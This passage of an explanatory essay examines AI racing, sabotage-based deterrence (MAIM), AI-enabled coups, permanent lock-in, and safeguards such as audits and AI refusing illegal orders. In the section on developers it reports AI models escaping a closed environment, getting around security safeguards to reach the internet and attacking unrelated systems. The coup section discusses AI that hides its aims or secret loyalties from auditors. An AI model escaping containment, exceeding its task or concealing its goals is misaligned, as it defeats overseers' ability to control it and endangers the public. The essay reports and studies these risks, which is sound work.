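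A single project would have no Western rivals to beat. Hadshar and Davidson thought this might reduce haste only a little, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down anyway. Competition also helps safety in some ways. For example, companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which is central to making AI chips. A government that had promoted its project as the way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop for tests, however large its lead.

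A lead is also worth less if others can steal it. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the model without training it. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also attract more determined attacks, and might need so many staff and buildings that spies would have more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson expected a merger to work better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has far more skill and would have an even stronger motive.

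Their main worry was that a project safe from competitors would lose the checks that competition provides. Rival developers know enough to recognize malpractice at another company and have a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives everyone else access to powerful AI. A single project would have no such rivals, and would probably work so closely with the government that neither could easily check the other. At worst, a small group could use the project to take power permanently.

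A merger can easily protect an AI project from both rivals and oversight. Protection from rivals may reduce haste, but without oversight nobody can correct mistakes or abuse. A law could try to protect the project only from rivals, by allowing it no competitors but requiring it to publish its risk analyses, stay out of politics and let other companies sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive, but a government can change the rules for a sole project whenever it likes. The two also asked what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once its AI systems had made it powerful enough.

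Supporters of a single project have good replies, several of which Hadshar and Davidson raised. Regulating a new and fast-moving industry is hard, so the realistic alternative may be several companies racing with little restraint. The government may be able to protect one project from spies but not five. China may lack the chips to speed up in response. Rising costs may also force the companies to merge eventually, so it would be better to design a good project early. Hadshar and Davidson agreed with designing one early if a merger were inevitable, but they didn't think it was. For instance, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support two developers.

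Another reply depends on how dangerous AI itself is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%, and noted that many people put it higher. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misaligned AI is 10%, the merger lowers it by only two points, which doesn't make up for the four it adds, but if the risk is 40%, the merger lowers it by eight. Someone who believes the higher figure could agree with Hadshar and Davidson about power and still want a single project.

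Some designs fall between one project and many. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Separate companies could instead be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Hadshar and Davidson also suggested making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one, so that they could still challenge its power. In the 2013 race model, though, a smaller lead leaves less room for caution unless enmity also falls.

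### Threatening to disable a leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should instead deter each other from seeking a dominant lead. They were responding partly to a US congressional commission that had suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build AI more capable than people. They expected China to try to disable such a project before the Americans could either lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else, since either outcome would threaten China's survival.

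They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A worried state would start by spying, then secretly interfere with a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally bomb them. Defence would be difficult, because a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

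Hendrycks and colleagues thought an unrestrained race would be worse. They worried that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing is not in a state's own interest, because it sacrifices some safety for speed and makes opponents more likely to race too.

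MAIM keeps a leader's power contestable because rivals can use sabotage to take away its lead. It may also frighten the leader, because a state can expect an attack if any rival believes its project is too dangerous. Even a careful project could look threatening from abroad, so some of this risk does not depend on how dangerous the project actually is.

How the leader reacts to deterrence depends on whether caution makes an attack less likely. A project might need six months if it rushes and a year if it tests properly. If rivals have a 10% chance of disabling it each month however careful it is, it has a 53% chance of finishing if it rushes but only 28% if it takes the year. Deterrence then encourages haste, and probably secrecy. If rivals can see that the project is being careful, and their chance of disabling it falls to 1% a month, it has an 89% chance of finishing even if it takes the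 year.

Several measures that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed would help rivals tell the difference. States could allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a site's code and report only whether it is developing a dangerous new model. They could also agree in advance how they would respond to particular actions. Other proposed measures include placing data centres far from cities to limit the damage, and agreeing not to fortify them so that the threat stays credible. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 to limit missile defences.

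Even with these measures, the standoff could be fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that even a rumour of fortified data centres could make rivals fear a reckless bid for dominance. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would give saboteurs cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a bug will not be deterred, and it may retaliate against an innocent rival if it wrongly blames sabotage for an ordinary failure.

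Foreign governments also couldn't be relied on to protect the leader's own citizens. They would act to save themselves, and might ignore a project that oppressed people at home as long as it seemed harmless abroad. Similarly, Myerson's captains could bring down a ruler who cheated them but had no reason to help his other subjects.

### How competition has affected developers

Competition has already changed what AI companies promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and remain more cautious than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, partly because it saw little point in stopping while others continued. Both companies made their caution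 depend more on their competitors' actions, as the race models would predict.

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where it was running, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. By then OpenAI was also asking for someone to slow the whole race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

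Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

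Anthropic's delay fits the idea that a leader has time to be careful. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described Anthropic as the company winning the race. But OpenAI slowed down when it was not clearly ahead, and fear of a disaster explains both decisions at least as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

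Competition still seems to limit how long a company will wait on its own. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants a law making every company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer he thinks a company can wait when its rivals must wait too, though Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that 14 days is far too short to matter and that companies should stop.

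Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that this makes other companies more interested in those practices. He admits that the tactic works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence in order to win a race on safety, when it could influence other companies from second place.

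A company that slows down while ahead may also have commercial reasons to want everyone else to slow down. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government limits could protect today's leading companies and their profits. OpenAI's leaders defended competition in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

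Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding back, because it may never release its most capable models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it was widening dangerously fast. Keeping an unsafe model from the public is cautious, but it also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's pauses.

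Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Unlike rival companies, these evaluators aren't trying to overtake Anthropic, so they can hold it accountable without pressuring it to rush. But Anthropic invited them voluntarily and could presumably remove them. Amodei wants governments to require every leading AI company to admit such evaluators, which would take that decision away from the companies.

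## AI that lets leaders rule without other people's cooperation

Every leader described so far has depended on other people. Idi Amin needed soldiers, some of whom revolted, and OpenAI needed its employees, who made the board take Sam Altman back. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by doing the work of soldiers, officials and employees. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. A leader with enough of these systems could break the law without help from anyone who might refuse.

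### How refusal limits rulers

Soldiers who seize a government still have to run the country. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. In established democracies, plotters seldom manage to seize power at all. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so they would probably not help a president carry out a coup.

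Coup plotters can exploit soldiers' expectations about what other soldiers will do. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and so back whichever side they think will win. Plotters capture a radio station and announce that the old government has fallen, which becomes believable when nobody contradicts it. In principle, a tenth of an army could overthrow a government that the rest preferred. People's refusal to cooperate has therefore never been a dependable safeguard, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

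The number of people a ruler needs still matters. Suppose that each person involved in an illegal plan independently has a 3% chance of exposing it, and that the ruler loses office if anyone does. In other respects he is like the secure official in the simple model, with $w=1$, $\delta=0.9$ and $h=0.05$, so he would lose 5.9 if removed.

| People the plan needs | Chance that someone exposes it $d$ | Expected loss from abuse | Result when $G=2$ |
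|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5.6 | Behaves |
| 20 | 46% | 2.7 | Behaves |
| 5 | 14% | 0.8 | Abuses |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | Abuses |

Abuse pays once the plan needs 13 people or fewer, so the ruler could become dangerous well before he had automated everything.

People influence each other's decisions to refuse orders, and AI systems would probably act even more alike. Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same order in the same way, so an army of them might all refuse or all obey, depending more on how they were trained than on how many there were.

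### Three ways to escape removal

The first risk Davidson and colleagues described is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and a crisis with a foreign rival might leave little time to argue. Davidson thought this could be legal under US law as written, although it would go against the spirit of the Constitution.

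A workforce of loyal AI systems would make it very hard to remove a leader for misconduct. A court can convict a president and a legislature can impeach him, but somebody has to enforce the decision, and nobody could if AI systems loyal to the president had replaced the police and the army. Leaders could also use AI to replace the officials who run elections or investigate corruption.

Myerson's captains could desert a leader who cheated them, but the leader could replace them with loyal AI systems, which would not desert him. By Myerson's reasoning, human supporters who foresee this should refuse to help him in the first place. Their refusal would stop him only if he had not already automated their jobs.

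The second risk is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve an army or a company while secretly serving one person. The head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, especially after AI has replaced the researchers who would have noticed. These systems could then pass the loyalty on to later generations, which a government might eventually adopt without knowing about it. Even courts and boards that still had all their powers could not punish the leader for misconduct nobody had discovered.

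By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims until they could act on them, but Davidson and colleagues thought such deception was basic and easy to detect. Detection methods should also improve, but auditors could miss hidden aims if they have weaker AI than the company they are auditing or too little access to its models.

The third risk is exclusive access to powerful AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading developers, and a few executives or officials at each could keep the best systems for themselves. They could use these systems to find legal loopholes, win over voters and outmanoeuvre the people trying to remove them. They could also conceal how capable the systems were.

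Davidson thought a loyal workforce might be enough for a coup by itself, but was much less sure that exclusive access would be. The most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and the government. These are forecasts, and in 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought they depended on AI far beyond what then existed. They expected AI that speeds up AI research to be one of the developments that concentrate power, and Amodei said in 2026 that this speed-up had begun.

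### From secure rule to lock-in

Even a ruler who is never removed from power will eventually die, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible for a regime to outlive its founders and keep their aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

The argument starts with preserving goals. An AI system that had learned its founders' aims in detail could explain centuries later how those aims apply to a technology the founders never imagined, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote an old constitution. Computers can also store information almost without error. If each copy of a digit has a separate 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. Keeping copies in many places would protect the information from any local disaster.

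The next step is automated enforcement. Institutions drift partly because the people who run them have their own aims. AI systems could instead do every job the regime needs. The regime's designers could test these systems in simulated crises and often reset them to an earlier state, and fresh copies could check on those that had been working longer. If some argument tended to change the systems' values, the regime could keep it away from them. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

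AI would also end the problem of succession, because AI systems don't age and medical advances might keep the ruler alive too. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so the argument depends more on automating the ruler's supporters than on extending the ruler's life.

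Those other reasons include invasion and rebellion. A regime that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies left, and if its loyal AI systems far outnumbered its subjects, it could watch people closely enough to prevent a revolt. It could do this in stages, first securing itself for a few decades and then using that time to secure itself for longer.

Finnveden and colleagues argued that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. They assumed that someone could make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. A dominant regime would find this easier than today's companies do, because it could use slow, expensive methods and would not need AI much smarter than people. If the regime failed to control its AI, they expected misaligned AI to take over, so people would not regain the power to remove their rulers. They were less certain that AI systems' values would stay fixed as the systems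 learned about the world.

World dominance looks like the weakest assumption. The longest-lasting version of the regime begins with most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create it. A dictator who controls one country still has foreign rivals, who may have powerful AI of their own and good reason to sabotage his. He also couldn't safely halt progress at home while his rivals continued theirs. A coup would lead to lock-in more easily if the country's AI were far ahead of everyone else's.

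Another reason for doubt is that kings once had absolute power but ended up as figureheads, as David Duvenaud noted in an interview with Wiblin, and English aristocrats largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A ruler might avoid their fate if he owned the AI that produced all new wealth, but might not if other people owned it.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of lock-in was hand-wavy. It relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, and *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough. But nobody can yet test that paper's main claims, because they concern machines and regimes that do not exist. Even if it is unrealistic for a regime to last a million years, one that nobody could remove for a century would be bad enough.

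### Would a permanently safe ruler have any reason to repress?

If fear causes much of the harm that rulers do, a ruler whom nobody could remove might behave quite well. He would not need to imprison rivals or choose incompetent advisers over capable ones, because nobody could threaten his position. He would also have little reason to rob anyone out of greed. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, he could keep 99% of it and still leave everyone else with as much as they have now.

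Davidson accepted part of this argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thought ruthless people often do harm as a means to something else, and that someone who already led the world and had all the wealth he wanted would have less reason to do harm.

Maner and Mead's experiments partly support the argument. Even their most dominant leaders acted selfishly only when their position was insecure, but those leaders had little power. Frantz and colleagues found that repression increases as dictators concentrate power, though those dictators could still fall. No study can settle the question, because no ruler has ever been completely safe.

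A ruler like this would also lose one of the main reasons to treat people well. Olson's bandit spares villagers because he lives off their work, but this ruler would live off machines, so his subjects' welfare would depend entirely on what he happened to want. Davidson and colleagues compared the situation to the resource curse, in which governments that get their income from natural resources instead of taxes become less accountable.

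A ruler might want something that wealth can't buy. One who wants to remake society, as Stalin and Mao did, may insist that everyone share his beliefs and persecute even harmless dissenters. These are real cases, although both men also had rivals to fear. Davidson pointed out that other rulers might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, but he gave no evidence of how common these motives are among people who seize power.

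A well-meaning ruler could also make terrible mistakes. Egorov and Sonin's model gives some reason for optimism, because a ruler with no one to fear can safely appoint the best advisers. AI might also advise him very well, but nobody could make him listen. If he had used AI to lock in his values permanently, the safeguards that kept them from drifting might also block any argument that he was wrong.

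Selection makes all of these problems more likely. Suppose that one in 20 of the people who get a chance to seize power is ruthless, and that half of the ruthless people would take it, compared with 2% of the others. Then 57% of those who seized power would be ruthless. These numbers are invented. The evidence for selection is indirect, because the testosterone research that Maner and Case cite concerns ordinary hierarchies, not coups.

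Even if the safe-ruler argument is right, it applies only once no one can remove the ruler. Until then he would have more to fear than most rulers, because his opponents would know this was their last chance to stop him.

Davidson also leaned towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person, partly because of the traits each has been selected for. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, while evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for being selfish. If an AI system seized power, its training would have partly failed, but he thought the training might still have given it good values even if it hadn't made it obedient. He also expected AI to be less vengeful than people and less prone to disastrous errors.

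He also had doubts about this. Future AI systems' values are much harder to predict than people's, and training them mostly to complete tasks could leave them with goals of little value to anyone. A commenter on the original post, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. Neither side has evidence from an actual takeover, and people could not remove either kind of ruler.

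### Safeguards that do not help rivals

Giving rivals the means to overthrow a powerful leader would help check him, but it would also endanger a leader who had done nothing wrong. Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues proposed avoid that danger. They acknowledged that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thought that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that early safeguards could prevent such opportunities. Leaders also have more reason to agree to limits before any of them knows who will end up with the most power.

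The most promising safeguard is to require AI systems to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Soldiers who do this, human or artificial, protect a lawful president from plotters and everyone else from a president who breaks the law. Leaders are then less likely to be removed arbitrarily but can still be removed for their conduct, as the Spartan oath was meant to ensure. Davidson and colleagues also suggested that large groups of autonomous weapons should need several people's approval before acting, or should take orders only through officers who each command a few. Inside companies, AI systems should refuse to help executives escape their board's oversight.

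Such rules are hard to write because the law is often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis. If AI systems always deferred to a supreme court, the judges could stage a coup themselves, whereas human officials would probably ignore a court that suddenly claimed to run the country. If the systems interpreted the law themselves, somebody might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues' firmest advice was to test the systems on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relied on them.

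They also hoped that contracts could restrict how governments use AI, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this protection is weak, because the government can turn to companies that make fewer demands. These limits would work better if the law required every supplier to include them.

Buying military AI from several suppliers limits the damage that one hidden loyalty could do, but it also creates more places to hide one. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. With a single supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole force is compromised. With three equal suppliers, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises from 5% to about 14%.

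A plotter who controls a third of the forces may be able to seize power. Davidson said that 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Using several suppliers is therefore much safer than using one only if the uncompromised systems would defend the lawful government, which requires them to recognize it. The suppliers would also need to avoid designing their weapons with the same company's AI, which could give all the weapons the same flaw.

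Sharing access to powerful AI comes closest to arming rivals, so Davidson and colleagues would share different abilities with different people. They would make help with planning and strategy widely available. They would give hacking tools first to those who defend important systems, and give employees and auditors the AI that does AI research. They would not share military abilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee their use. This would give other people the means to notice and resist a coup without giving each of them military abilities. Sharing access this way would be harder to arrange in a single national project.

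Outside auditors threaten honest leaders even less, because they can report misconduct but cannot take over. To find a hidden loyalty in a model, they would need to examine its internal workings, its training data and preferably its training code. They could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and use it later to check that nobody had altered the model.

The United States is about to try a limited form of outside audit. In September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

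The companies agreed to deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

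These commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Even then, each company would hire its own auditor, which could encourage the kind of leniency found in Brazil among auditors chosen by politicians. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself.

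None of the listed commitments covers how the government uses AI, although heads of state are among the people Davidson and colleagues thought most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. The task force that agreed on the deadlines belongs to the president's administration, and one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues recommended giving information about powerful AI to legislators from every major party as well as to the executive. If the auditors also reported to Congress, they could help it check both the companies and the president.
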